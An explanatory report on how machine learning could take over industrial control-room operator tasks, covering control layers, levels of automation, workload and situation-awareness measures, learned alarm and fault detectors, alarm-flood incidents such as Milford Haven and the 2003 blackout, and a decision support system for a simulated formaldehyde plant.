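# Human supervision and full automation in industrial control: which operator tasks machine learning should take over

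## How a plant is controlled and what its operators do

Refineries, chemical plants and power stations run mostly by automatic control. Operators in a control room follow the process on screens, choose the values that the automatic equipment should hold, and step in when something goes wrong, but they do not move each valve by hand. Engineers call this supervisory control. Machine learning, meaning software that derives its rules from data, can now do parts of the operator's work. For each task, a person could decide, approve what the software proposes, supervise software that acts by itself, or not be involved. The right choice can differ between two tasks at the same desk, and it depends first on what the plant's older equipment already does.

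### The layers of control

A methanol storage tank has most of the layers on a small scale. For *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) simulated a formaldehyde plant with such a tank to test a decision support system, which is software that diagnoses a situation or recommends an action but leaves the action to the operator. The plant makes 10,000 kg of 30% formaldehyde solution an hour from methanol and air. A pump draws methanol out of the tank, and nitrogen flows in above the liquid to fill the space. Too much nitrogen can burst the tank, and too little can let the pressure inside drop until the outside air crushes it.

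The lowest layer consists of sensors, which measure pressure, level and flow, and of the valves and pumps that change them. Feedback controllers come next. Each one compares a measurement with a set point, the value it has to hold, and moves a valve to shrink the difference. The commonest type, the PID controller, computes its output *u* from the error *e*, which is the set point minus the measurement:

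$$u(t) = K\left[e(t) + \frac{1}{T_i}\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + T_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}\right]$$

The first term responds to the present error, the integral term to error that has persisted, and the derivative term to how fast the error is changing. An engineer sets the three constants *K*, *T<sub>i</sub>* and *T<sub>d</sub>* when tuning the controller. The output goes straight to the valve without anyone's approval, which makes this closed-loop control. In the simulated plant, the automatic system normally keeps the nitrogen flow at 3.9 to 4 cubic metres an hour. This flow is physically plausible because making 3,000 kg of formaldehyde an hour takes at least 3,200 kg of methanol, or about 4 cubic metres of liquid, and the nitrogen roughly replaces that volume.

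Single loops struggle where one valve disturbs several measurements at once, as in a distillation column. Many large plants therefore have a layer of optimising controllers, which adjust the set points of the loops below. The usual method is model predictive control. The controller holds a model of how the process responds, predicts the next *N* time steps, and looks for the series of moves Δ*u* that minimises

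$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}(y_k - r_k)^2 + \lambda\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}(\Delta u_k)^2$$

while respecting limits on temperatures, pressures and valve positions. Here *y<sub>k</sub>* is the predicted measurement, *r<sub>k</sub>* its target, *M* the number of moves the controller plans, and λ a penalty on large moves. The controller makes only the first move, measures again and repeats the calculation. Engineers often obtain the model by stepping a valve and recording what follows, so plants were running on models fitted to data long before anyone spoke of machine learning in the control room.

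When a measurement crosses a preset limit despite all this, an alarm sounds and a line appears on the operator's screen. The simulated plant has 80 alarms at three priority levels, including nuisance alarms unrelated to the problem at hand. An alarm does not change anything in the plant by itself, so it is useful only if the operator notices it, understands it and acts. The operator does all three through the human-machine interface (HMI), which is the set of screens, alarms and controls used to monitor and act on the process.

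The safety instrumented system is separate from these layers, with its own sensors, logic and valves, so that a fault in the ordinary control system cannot disable the protection as well. It brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement passes a limit, for instance by stopping the pump before the tank's pressure falls too far. Engineers calculate how much risk each layer must remove. Purely mechanical devices may provide further backup, such as a relief valve that lets gas into a tank under vacuum.

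Every layer of control except the operator's was automatic before machine learning. Pneumatic feedback controllers were common by the 1940s, and refineries adopted model predictive control in the 1970s. Alarms and safety trips follow fixed rules that an engineer can read and test. Nobody now proposes that a person should go back to keeping a nitrogen flow steady by hand. The open choices concern work that designers could not easily write down as rules, and the operator does most of that work.

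### The operator's tasks

An operator's work consists of monitoring the process, detecting problems, diagnosing their causes, deciding what to do, acting, and coordinating with field staff, who work among the equipment. *Experiment data* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) divides the work at the same simulated plant into four broader stages: monitoring, alarm handling, recovery planning, and intervention, which includes troubleshooting, control and checking the result.

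In normal operation, monitoring takes up much of the shift. The operator scans trends for slow drift, changes set points when the feed or the product changes, and arranges with field staff to take samples or isolate a pump for maintenance. Diagnosis is occasional, and there is usually time for it. During an upset, all six tasks have to be done within minutes and start to compete for the operator's attention. According to Mietkiewicz and colleagues, the operator has to combine several readings, allow for outside factors such as the weather, and predict what each possible action would do. Alarms can make this easier or harder. *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) singles out the case in which many alarms arrive within a short period and give the operator more information than anyone can use.

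Suppose that the automatic pressure control on the methanol tank fails and the nitrogen flow falls away while the pump keeps running. The pressure follows from the gas law,

$$p = \frac{mRT}{MV}$$

where *m* is the mass of nitrogen in the tank, *V* the space above the liquid, *T* the temperature, *M* the molar mass of nitrogen and *R* the gas constant. The pump lowers the liquid, so *V* grows. With no fresh nitrogen *m* stays the same, and *p* has to fall.

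The model by Mietkiewicz and colleagues treats 101,200 to 102,600 pascals as safe, and the loss of the tank as certain below 96,800. The critical pressure is only a little more than 4% below the bottom of the safe range, but at that pressure the outside air presses on each square metre of wall with a net force equal to the weight of about 460 kg. The operator has more time if the gas space is larger. If the pump removes 4 cubic metres an hour, no nitrogen enters and evaporating methanol adds no gas, the pressure falls from the bottom of the safe range to the critical level in about seven minutes in a space of 10 cubic metres, and in more than an hour in a space of 100 cubic metres.

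An operator who is monitoring well may notice the flow trend changing before any alarm sounds. Otherwise, the operator detects the problem only when the alarm sounds, and has to pick that alarm out from any others sounding. Amazu and colleagues gave participants the goal of keeping a low-pressure switch from activating within seven minutes of the first alarm.

The screen shows the nitrogen valve in automatic mode, which should deliver about 4 cubic metres an hour, but the flow is far below that. The diagnosis rests on this discrepancy, which means that either the controller or the nitrogen source has failed. The first readings fit both explanations.

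So the operator decides on a step that makes sense if the controller is at fault, which is to control the valve manually and set a flow of between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. The upper part of that range exceeds the normal flow because the tank has to recover lost pressure. The operator then switches the valve to manual, enters the new value and watches the pressure. If the flow rises, the controller was at fault and the pressure recovers. If nothing happens, the fault is in the primary source, and the operator must change over to the backup supply. While the backup starts up, which takes two minutes, the operator turns down the pump to slow the loss of pressure, then returns the pump to automatic once the tank is stable.

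The action was also a test that continued the diagnosis. An operator who was only carrying out someone else's instruction would have had less reason to notice what the valve's response showed. This link between diagnosis and action matters for any plan to automate one task and leave the next to the operator.

Operators have to coordinate with others when they can't fix a fault from the control room, as would happen if the nitrogen valve had seized. The simulated plant includes such a case in another section, where the temperature control of the heat recovery equipment fails. The operator tries adjusting a cooling-water flow and, when that doesn't work, consults a supervisor, who sends a field operator to the equipment. Until the repair is done, the control room operator has to keep the reactor from overheating by adjusting its cooling by hand, and each operator needs to know what the other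 has changed.

### Stages and levels of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a framework for choosing which functions to automate and how far. It divides them into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying the decision out. Of the operator's tasks, monitoring belongs to the first stage and diagnosis to the second, with detection between them. Deciding and acting belong to the third and fourth. Coordination has no stage of its own because it can involve more than one. For example, a field operator who reports that a valve has seized is supplying information, and one who frees it on request is carrying out a decision.

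A designer can automate each stage to a different extent. On the methanol tank, instruments collect the readings and a motor moves the valve automatically, but the automated analysis in between only compares the readings with limits. Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. For example, an operator who no longer adjusts the nitrogen flow must now notice when the controller has stopped adjusting it.

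The other half of the description is how authority is divided between the person and the computer. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, set out a scale of ten levels, from a person who does everything to a computer that does. The four options for an operator task map fairly well onto the version that Parasuraman and colleagues later used, which is roughly as follows.

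| Level | What the computer does | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Decides |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Decides |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Decides |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Decides |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approves |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Supervises |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Supervises |
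| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Stays out |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person | Stays out |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Stays out |

A human is in the loop when the system's action needs a person's decision or approval, as it does at every level of the scale up to 5. Software that recommends 5.6 cubic metres of nitrogen an hour and waits for the operator to enter the number is at level 4. Abbas and colleagues suggest that their support tool could run the recovery itself once the operator approves, which is level 5.

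A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Level 6 clearly fits this definition. Level 7 fits only if the operator can still undo the action after learning of it, which depends more on the physics of the plant than on the design of the screen. An operator has plenty of time to reconsider a mistaken nitrogen setting on a tank that allows an hour for correction, but is supervising in name only if the tank allows seven minutes and another alarm takes up five of them.

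Full automation means that the system carries out a given task with no person expected to approve or watch each action. The scale is a slightly awkward guide to this because its upper levels differ in what the computer reports, while the definition depends on what the operator is expected to do. A safety trip is reported to the operator immediately, as at level 7, but it counts as full automation because no one relies on the operator to watch it and cancel it. The PID controller on the nitrogen valve also counts. The term always applies to a particular task, so a plant with many such controllers can still depend on its operators for everything else.

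Stage and level together give the degree of automation, meaning how far the machine's share of the work extends from sensing towards acting and how much authority it has there. The concept is much more useful for describing a system than for predicting how people will behave with it. Jamieson and Skraaning, in a reply to the human-factors researcher David Kaber, accept that models of this kind may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that their predictions can differ from what is observed. The tank example gives one reason to expect this, since the models place information before action and the operator there had to act to find out what was wrong.

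### Workload and situation awareness

Researchers mostly measure two things to find out how a given degree of automation affects operators. The first is workload, the mental demand a task makes on the operator. Hart and Staveland, who introduced the standard questionnaire for it in 1988, define it as the cost to a person of reaching a particular level of performance. By that definition, workload depends on the person as much as on the task, so two operators can save the same tank in the same time while one works comfortably and the other works as hard as they can.

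Their questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index or NASA-TLX, asks for ratings of mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. NASA lists process control among the settings in which researchers have used it. In the full procedure the person also compares the six factors in pairs, fifteen pairs in all, and says which of the two contributed more to the workload. The number of times a factor wins becomes its weight *w<sub>i</sub>*, and the score is

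$$\text{TLX} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i r_i$$

where *r<sub>i</sub>* is the rating. Many studies skip the comparisons. Mietkiewicz and colleagues took the plain mean of the six ratings, each on a scale of 1 to 7. The shortcut can matter in a control room, where people sit down to work. Imagine an operator who rates the nitrogen failure 6 for mental demand, 6 for time pressure, 5 for effort, 3 for performance, 3 for frustration and 1 for physical demand. The mean is 4. With weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 in the same order, the score is 5.2.

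A low score can also be a problem, because an operator with little to do can lose track of the process. The second measure is therefore situation awareness, an operator's grasp of what the plant is doing, why, and what it will do next. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Mantua, 2023) presents the most widely used account, by the engineer Mica Endsley, which has three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and projecting what comes next. For the tank, these would be seeing that the nitrogen flow is low, understanding that automatic control has failed, and knowing that the pressure will reach its limit in a few minutes. Mantua reports that operators with better awareness tend to perform better and make fewer errors, but that there is no single standard way to measure it.

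One common method is to ask people afterwards. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), they rate ten items from 1 to 7. Three concern the demand that the situation made on their attention, four the supply of attention they had available, and three their understanding. The totals combine as

$$\text{SART} = U - (D - S)$$

so that awareness rises with understanding *U* and falls when demand *D* outruns supply *S*. Salmon, in *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*, points out that researchers usually build a measure around a particular theory, and that SART reflects a view of awareness centred on attention, different from Endsley's three levels. It has a plainer weakness too. An operator who never noticed the falling nitrogen flow does not know that there was anything to miss, and may give a high rating in all sincerity.

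The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) puts questions to operators while they work, with the screens still in view. Amazu and colleagues asked theirs around the sixth, eighth and twelfth minutes of each run, to cover perception, comprehension and projection, and recorded ratings from 1 to 5 for monitoring, planning and intervention. Asking during the task relies less on memory, but it interrupts operators, and a question about the tank may prompt them to look at it. The experimenters questioned participants with the AI support system right after particular actions and the other groups at set times, so a difference in scores between those groups could come partly from the timing. SART and SPAM can also give conflicting results for the same people, as they did in the formaldehyde plant experiment, so a finding that automation lowered awareness means little unless the reader knows which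 method produced it.

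## Machine learning that filters alarms and detects faults

Operators rely heavily on alarms to know what a process is doing, and in most plants these alarms still have fixed limits. Machine learning can supplement them by flagging unusual behaviour before any reading crosses a limit and by sorting the alarms that arrive afterwards. The software analyses information and leaves the decision to the operator.

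### Fixed limits and alarm floods

The International Society of Automation (ISA, 2022) defines an alarm as a signal that alerts the operator to a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition that needs a timely response. Many plants' alarm lists are full of signals that need no response and so are not alarms by this definition.

*OperAItor* (2026), which describes a system of AI agents for running chemical processes, uses the standard alarm logic. A high alarm with limit *L* becomes active when the measurement reaches *L* and clears only when the measurement falls below *L* − *h*. The margin *h*, called hysteresis, prevents chattering, in which a reading that wobbles around the limit sets off the alarm repeatedly.

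Engineers choose each limit for one measurement at a time, but the measurements change together. Suppose the nitrogen supply to the methanol tank fails and the safety system stops the pump. The operator gets alarms for low nitrogen flow, low tank pressure and a stopped pump. The reactor downstream then loses its methanol feed, so its temperature drifts and the product goes off specification, with an alarm for each. Many instruments also have a second, more urgent limit, which adds further alarms. All these alarms are correct and have the same cause. In a large refinery, a single fault can produce hundreds of alarms in this way. Manca and Fay (2024) point out in *Convolutional kernel-based classification of industrial alarm floods* that the order of arrival is a poor guide to the cause, because a tight limit far from the fault can trip before a loose one next to it.

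The best-known case is the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. A lightning storm upset several units that morning, and operators spent hours trying to keep the plant running. A valve that should have let liquid out of a distillation column was shut, but the control system showed it as open. Liquid built up until it overflowed into the flare system, where a pipe broke and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons. The explosion injured 26 people. In the eleven minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, an average of one every 2.4 seconds.

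*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's safety regulator, the HSE, says that the excessive number of alarms made the operators' response less effective. It also criticises the attempts to keep the unit running and the screens, which gave no overview of the process. Even with fewer alarms, the operators would still have seen a valve marked open. They also needed an indication that liquid was entering the column and not leaving it.

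The usual targets for alarm rates come from three documents. ISA-18.2 is an American standard last revised in 2016. Its international counterpart is IEC 62682, whose current edition is IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022). EEMUA 191 is a guide from a British association of equipment users, and its fourth edition is EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) combines targets for a single operator's console from the editions then in force.

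| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of alarms in ten minutes | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Highest number in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | More than 2.5% |
| Alarms that have stayed active for a long time, such as a day | Fewer than 5 (ISA and IEC) or 10 (EEMUA) | More than 20 |

An alarm flood starts when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when fewer than five do. The two Milford Haven operators received alarms at about 25 times the rate that starts a flood. The target of one alarm in ten minutes is based on an estimate that an operator needs about ten minutes to assess a problem, act, and see the process respond. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, all three documents give 12 new alarms an hour as the most an operator can manage over the long term, and the targets come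 largely from the practical experience of companies on the committees. These targets are sensible rules of thumb, but no experiment has established the exact number of alarms at which an operator stops coping.

Plants can reduce their alarm rates a lot without machine learning. In an alarm review, which the industry calls rationalisation, engineers delete alarms that need no response and adjust limits, delays and priorities. The IChemE Safety Centre suggests that an existing plant start with the few alarms that repeat most often. A review works best on alarms that should never have sounded, and helps less with a flood of correct alarms or a fault that has not yet pushed any single reading past its limit.

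### How a learned detector works

A learned detector analyzes many measurements together. To build one, engineers collect weeks or months of readings from normal operation, remove any upsets and maintenance periods, and fit a model to the rest. Principal component analysis, which process plants have used since the early 1990s, finds a few combinations of measurements that account for most of the variation and reconstructs every reading from them. An autoencoder does much the same with a neural network that compresses the readings in a narrow middle layer and then reconstructs them. Other networks predict the next readings from recent ones.

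The model works well on data that resemble its training data and badly on data that do not. Its error is therefore a measure of how unfamiliar the plant's behaviour is. A common score for *n* measurements is

$$s(t)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{x_i(t)-\hat{x}_i(t)}{\sigma_i}\right)^2$$

where *x<sub>i</sub>* is the reading, *x̂<sub>i</sub>* is the model's value for it, and *σ<sub>i</sub>* is the usual size of the error in normal operation. Engineers run the model on normal data that it has not seen before and choose a threshold that few of those scores exceed. In operation, a score above the threshold produces an alert.

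If the nitrogen flow into the methanol tank drops to 3.65 cubic metres an hour while the pump runs as usual, a fixed alarm set at 3 does not sound. The model, fitted to months of data in which nitrogen replaced what the pump removed, predicts a flow of 3.95. If its usual error is 0.1, the flow is off by three times that amount, which is squared to add 9 to the score. If pressure and level are each off by half their usual error, they add 0.25 apiece. The total of 9.5 exceeds a threshold of, say, 8, and 95% of it comes from the nitrogen flow. The alert can show that share, so the operator knows where to look. Tan, Schmidt and colleagues describe such a tool from the automation company ABB, which uses autoencoders and other networks and highlights the signals responsible for each alert.

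An anomaly score does not measure danger. A deliberate switch to a product that was not in the training data can produce a higher score than a dangerous leak. A model that predicts each reading from the last few can also miss a slow drift, because those earlier readings have drifted too.

### Results on simulators and on real data

Most of the evidence for learned detectors comes from simulators, and it is too favourable. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) compared 11 detectors, each limited to 0.1% false alarms, on a simulated chemical process and on recordings from a real facility that circulates liquid sodium. The same kinds of disturbance, such as drifting sensors and induced oscillations, were added to both datasets. They imitated cyberattacks, so the results may not carry over exactly to ordinary faults.

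On the simulator, at the second of four severity levels, the classical statistical methods detected every instance of six of the seven disturbances. The neural networks detected at least 89% of instances for only two. Detection rates were lower on the real plant's data, by amounts that varied with the detector and the disturbance, and the neural networks ranked last. Detectors that ranked high on one process tended to rank high on the other, so a simulator can help engineers choose a detector, but they can't use it to predict how often the detector will work on a real plant. Blakely also cites an earlier benchmark of thirty methods by Hartung and colleagues, in which scores on two pilot plants were far below those usually published for the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have used as a standard test since 1993.

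*Continual Learning at the Edge* (2025) tested a learned alarm on cheese production. The model was trained on 317 labelled samples and then tested on 50 production runs. It raised an alarm on 17 of the 24 defective runs and 4 of the 26 good ones, so 81% of its alarms were right. But almost half of the test runs were defective. If only 1% were defective and the model's detection and false alarm rates stayed the same, about 4% of its alarms would be right.

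Accuracy is also misleading when faults are rare. If 1% of readings were abnormal, a program that always reports "normal" would be right 99% of the time. In *AI-Powered Machine Learning Approaches for Fault Diagnosis in Industrial Pumps* (2025), one classifier was 97–99% accurate on real data but caught between 0% and 67% of the cases it was supposed to find, depending on the measurement.

### Rare faults and false alerts

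Consider a detector that scores the plant once a minute. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of these one-minute windows holds a fault, or about one a week. The detector catches 99% of the faulty windows and wrongly flags 0.5% of the normal ones, which sounds excellent. The probability that an alert is real is

$$P(\text{fault}\mid\text{alert})=\frac{0.99\times0.0001}{0.99\times0.0001+0.005\times0.9999}\approx0.019$$

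Only about 2% of alerts are real. The operator gets about 7 false alerts over the 1,440 windows in a day.

Seven false alerts a day from one detector is well within the guidance, which allows one alarm every ten minutes, or 144 a day. But a plant may use a separate detector for each major piece of equipment, and twenty detectors at one console would produce 140 false alerts a day, nearly the whole allowance. Operators may also come to distrust all the detectors.

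Raising the threshold reduces false alerts, but the detector then misses more faults. The second row of the table below shows the detector just described, and the other rows use invented but plausible rates.

| Threshold | Faults caught | Normal windows flagged | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are real | Faults missed a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99.9% | 2% | 29 | 0.5% | Fewer than 1 |
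| Medium | 99% | 0.5% | 7 | 2% | Fewer than 1 |
| High | 90% | 0.05% | 0.7 | 15% | 5 |
| Very high | 70% | 0.01% | 0.1 | 41% | 16 |

The best row depends on what happens when the detector misses a fault. If the fixed alarms stay in place, the operator loses only some advance warning, and a high threshold makes sense. If the detector has replaced those alarms, the operator may get no warning. The methanol tank should therefore keep its low-pressure alarm, however good the detector is.

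Engineers can also require several high scores in a row before the detector shows an alert. This removes brief false alerts, while a lasting fault still has several chances to be detected, so the arithmetic above somewhat understates how well real detectors perform. But waiting for three one-minute windows would use three of the seven minutes available on a small tank.

### Matching a flood to past floods

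During an alarm flood, the operator already knows that something is wrong, so it is more useful to tell them whether the same thing has happened before. Flood classification compares the current alarms with labelled floods from the plant's history and returns the closest match, along with the cause that engineers found at the time.

The simplest methods compare only which alarms sounded. For two sets of alarms *A* and *B*, the Jaccard distance is

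$$d(A,B)=1-\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If today's flood contains alarms 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a past one contained 1, 2, 3 and 5, they share three of five distinct alarms, so the distance between them is 0.4. The order of the alarms doesn't affect this distance, which helps when two floods with the same cause unfold slightly differently. However, two faults that set off the same alarms in quite different patterns look identical. Other methods align the two sequences, as biologists do with DNA, but stray alarms can disrupt the alignment.

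Manca and Fay keep more of the information by representing each alarm as a line over time that is high while the alarm is active and low otherwise. Their method first passes a large set of short filters over these lines to extract features of their timing and shape. A set of linear classifiers then picks the known type of alarm flood that fits best. Finally, the method compares the new flood's distance from past examples of that type with the distances between those examples. If the new flood is too far away by this measure, the software reports a new kind of flood. The method can classify a flood while it is still growing and update the result as more alarms arrive.

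The last step matters most for safety, because a confident match to the wrong past flood could send the operator to the wrong equipment. It is also hard. *Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (2025) explains that when a plant runs in several modes, examples of one fault can form several clusters. A boundary wide enough to contain them all may also include previously unseen faults.

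On public data from the Tennessee Eastman simulation, Manca and Fay's method did better overall than two simple baselines and four published methods. In a real plant, someone also has to label past alarm floods correctly. A refinery may have thousands of hours of alarm records but only a handful of examples of the flood that matters most.

### Hidden alarms, drift and silence

Software that groups alarms under a probable cause can also hide the ones it treats as consequences. Suppose a falling level in the methanol tank usually goes with a routine transfer to another tank, so the filter has learned to hide the low-level alarm during transfers. If the tank starts to leak during a transfer, the filter hides the one alarm that would have revealed the leak. Operators' past behaviour can also mislead a filter. If they have dismissed an alarm five hundred times, the records used to train the filter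 mark it as a nuisance.

People make the same mistake without software. On 22 January 2018, a blowout at a gas well in Oklahoma killed five workers. The US Chemical Safety Board found that the drillers had turned off the rig's alarm system. According to the consultancy exida, the board also criticised the lack of alarms suited to each stage of the work. A crew that gets irrelevant alarms all day has a reason to silence them, so leaving every alarm on is not necessarily safer. A reasonable compromise is a filter that deletes no alarms and leaves the most critical ones alone, but can move others down the list or into a group that the operator can open. The guidance already requires something similar when an operator temporarily hides ("shelves") a nuisance alarm, with controls such as a time limit to bring it back.

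Drift is a slower problem. ISA warns that even a good alarm system can deteriorate as sensors and process conditions change, and a learned detector depends on many more of those conditions than a fixed limit does. If the plant fits a larger methanol pump, the normal nitrogen flow rises, and the detector may flag every minute of healthy operation. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection through Mass Repulsing Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that a detector trained in one operating mode of the Tennessee Eastman process may not work in another. Retraining can correct this, but someone who knows the plant has to approve the data. If a heat exchanger is slowly fouling, a model retrained automatically on recent data accepts a little more fouling as normal each time, and the alert may never come.

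The most dangerous failure of an alarm system may be one that operators get no sign of. On 14 August 2003, the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, stalled while processing an event. The software contained no machine learning. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* puts the last valid alarm at 14:14. The rest of the control system kept collecting mostly valid data, but the operators received no more alarms and did not know it. Nothing in the system was set up to warn them of the failure.

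At 14:32 a neighbouring company telephoned about a line that had briefly tripped. FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report. The main server failed at 14:41, and its work, including the stalled alarm program, moved to a backup, which failed 13 minutes later. Automatic pages went to the computer staff, who did not tell the control room. They restarted the main server at 15:08, and its diagnostics showed every process running, but the alarms were still frozen. Between 15:05 and 15:41 three major lines touched overgrown trees and shut down, each carrying less than its rated load. A control room operator told the computer staff about the frozen alarms at 15:42, 88 minutes after the last valid alarm. The wider collapse began less than half an hour later. *IT Role Cited in Blackout* (Fonseca, 2004) reports that it cut power to some 50 million customers in seven states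 and Ontario.

The software failure was only part of the cause. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the report of the North American body responsible for grid reliability, attributes the blackout to the decisions and omissions of people and organisations, and rejects the explanation that an alarm processor failed or a tree touched a line. Anyone installing a learned detector can still learn from the software failure. A check that the program was running would have passed at 15:08. A useful check sends a test event through the whole chain and confirms that an alert appears on the operator's screen. Learned detectors need this check even more than ordinary alarms do, because frozen input can look normal. If the data link keeps repeating the last good readings, the model reconstructs them well and its anomaly score stays low.

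### Results in working plants

The largest recent reduction in alarms came from ordinary review of alarm settings. Emerson (2026), an automation company, reported in July that the Petromidia refinery in Romania had cut its alarms from more than two million a month in normal operation to fewer than 50,000. The announcement does not mention machine learning. Emerson's software collected the alarm records and displayed the most frequent, longest-standing and least useful alarms on dashboards. Engineers then checked proposed changes to alarm limits, priorities and suppression against plant data.

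Fifty thousand alarms a month is still about 12 every ten minutes across the refinery. Emerson says the rates now fall within EEMUA 191, which it quotes as allowing one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation. To meet that limit, about a dozen operator positions would have to share the alarms evenly, and the announcement does not give the number of positions. With a dozen positions, each would have received almost 40 alarms every ten minutes before the project, so the improvement is large even if the rates still exceed the limit.

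It is much less clear how much safer the refinery became. Oil & Gas Journal's *Digitalization paying off for Rompetrol's Petromidia refinery* lists improved safety among the results, but its alarm figures come from Emerson, and neither account reports incidents, missed alarms or response times. A plant could reach the same number of alarms by widening every limit until the alarms came too late to be useful. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) notes that companies struggle to reduce alarms while keeping operators aware of the plant's condition. One sign of safer operation at Petromidia would be that operators find the cause of an upset sooner than before.

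Learned detectors have reached working plants too, but with less public evidence of how well they work. Tan and colleagues tested ABB's tools on data from Draugen, a Norwegian oil platform, and report success without giving a false-alert rate for the detector. In a September 2026 announcement on Chemical Online, *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*, ControlRooms says its software is live at over 30 plants and finds anomalies before conventional alarms sound. The announcement gives no detection rate or false-alert rate, so a prospective buyer cannot work out how many of the alerts would be real.

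## Machine learning that recommends actions to the operator

A decision support system can propose a remedy for a fault, whereas a detector only shows the operator that something is wrong. Mietkiewicz and colleagues built such a system for the simulated formaldehyde plant by combining two methods. A dynamic influence diagram identifies the fault, predicts the next ten minutes and selects the best range for each setting. A reinforcement learning agent then narrows that range to a single value.

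### From readings to a recommendation

The diagram extends a Bayesian network, which is a set of variables with arrows between them. For the tank, the variables include the valve's mode, the nitrogen flow, the mass and volume of the gas, and the pressure. Each variable has a table with the probabilities of its possible values, given the values of the variables that point to it. The probability of any complete set of values is the product of the matching entries:

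$$P(X_1,\dots,X_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(X_i\mid\text{parents of }X_i)$$

Most of these entries come from physics and the designers' knowledge of the process. To fill in the pressure table, Mietkiewicz and colleagues drew 25 values from each range of gas mass and gas volume, calculated the pressures with the gas law, and counted how many fell into each pressure range. They suggest refining the tables with plant data later. The reinforcement learning agent was the only part of the tested version that learned.

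To find a fault, the software checks whether the readings fit together. For readings ε<sub>1</sub> to ε<sub>n</sub>, the measure of conflict is

$$\text{conf}=\log\frac{\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(\varepsilon_i)}{P(\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_n)}$$

A positive value means that the readings are less likely to occur together than if they were unrelated. As an invented example, suppose that the nitrogen valve is in automatic mode 95% of the time, that the flow is low 2% of the time, mostly during manual operation, and that automatic control has a 0.1% chance of having failed. If mode and flow were unrelated, the probability of seeing both "automatic" and "low" would be 0.95 × 0.02, or 0.019. But in automatic mode the flow is low only if the control has failed, so the true probability is 0.95 × 0.001, or 0.00095. The first probability is 20 times the second, and the natural logarithm of 20 is about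 3, which signals a conflict.

The software then adds a possible fault to the evidence and repeats the calculation. When that fault is failed control, the top of the fraction shrinks to 0.000019 while the bottom stays the same, and the logarithm drops to −3.9. This removes the conflict, so the software reports failed control as the fault.

Choosing a remedy requires two further kinds of node: the decisions open to the operator, and the costs of what might happen. The designers also repeat the network for ten steps of one minute each, so that the pressure predicted for one minute feeds into the prediction for the next. For each action *a*, the software weighs the utility *U* of every outcome *h<sub>j</sub>* by its probability given the evidence ε:

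$$EU(a)=\sum_{j}U(a,h_j)\,P(h_j\mid\varepsilon)$$

The software recommends the action with the lowest expected cost. Suppose that losing the tank costs $1 million, which is Mietkiewicz and colleagues' estimate for an explosion. If the chance of losing it is 60% in automatic mode, 10% with a manual flow of 2 to 4 cubic metres an hour, and 1% with a manual flow of 4 to 7, the expected costs are $600,000, $100,000 and $10,000, so the software recommends a flow of 4 to 7.

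The answer is a range because the tables grow quickly as the ranges get narrower. With ten ranges each for gas mass, gas volume and pressure, the pressure table has 1,000 entries. Halving the width of every range raises that to 8,000, and the software has to work through ten time steps while the operator waits.

The reinforcement learning agent supplies the missing precision. It is a neural network that learns by trial and error, in this case by adjusting a simulated process and receiving a reward after each move. The reward is

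$$r=-\sum_{i}|y_i-y_{i,\text{sp}}|$$

where *y<sub>i</sub>* is a measurement and *y<sub>i,sp</sub>* its set point, so the best possible reward is zero. Since a move that helps now can cause trouble later, training estimates the long-run value *Q* of taking action *a* in state *s*:

$$Q(s,a)=E\left[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here *s′* is the state that follows, *a′* the next action, and γ a factor that gives later rewards less weight. The state includes the current and previous measurements and the control actions that preceded them. The algorithm, TD3, trains two estimates of *Q* and uses the lower one, because a single estimate tends to be too high. The nitrogen flow, the pump power and the reactor's cooling each have a separate agent, which runs only when the diagram has detected a fault.

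No one can tell from the agent's network why it gave a particular answer, so the designers limit which answers the adviser shows. If the agent's value lies inside the diagram's range, the adviser shows that value. Otherwise, it shows the range.

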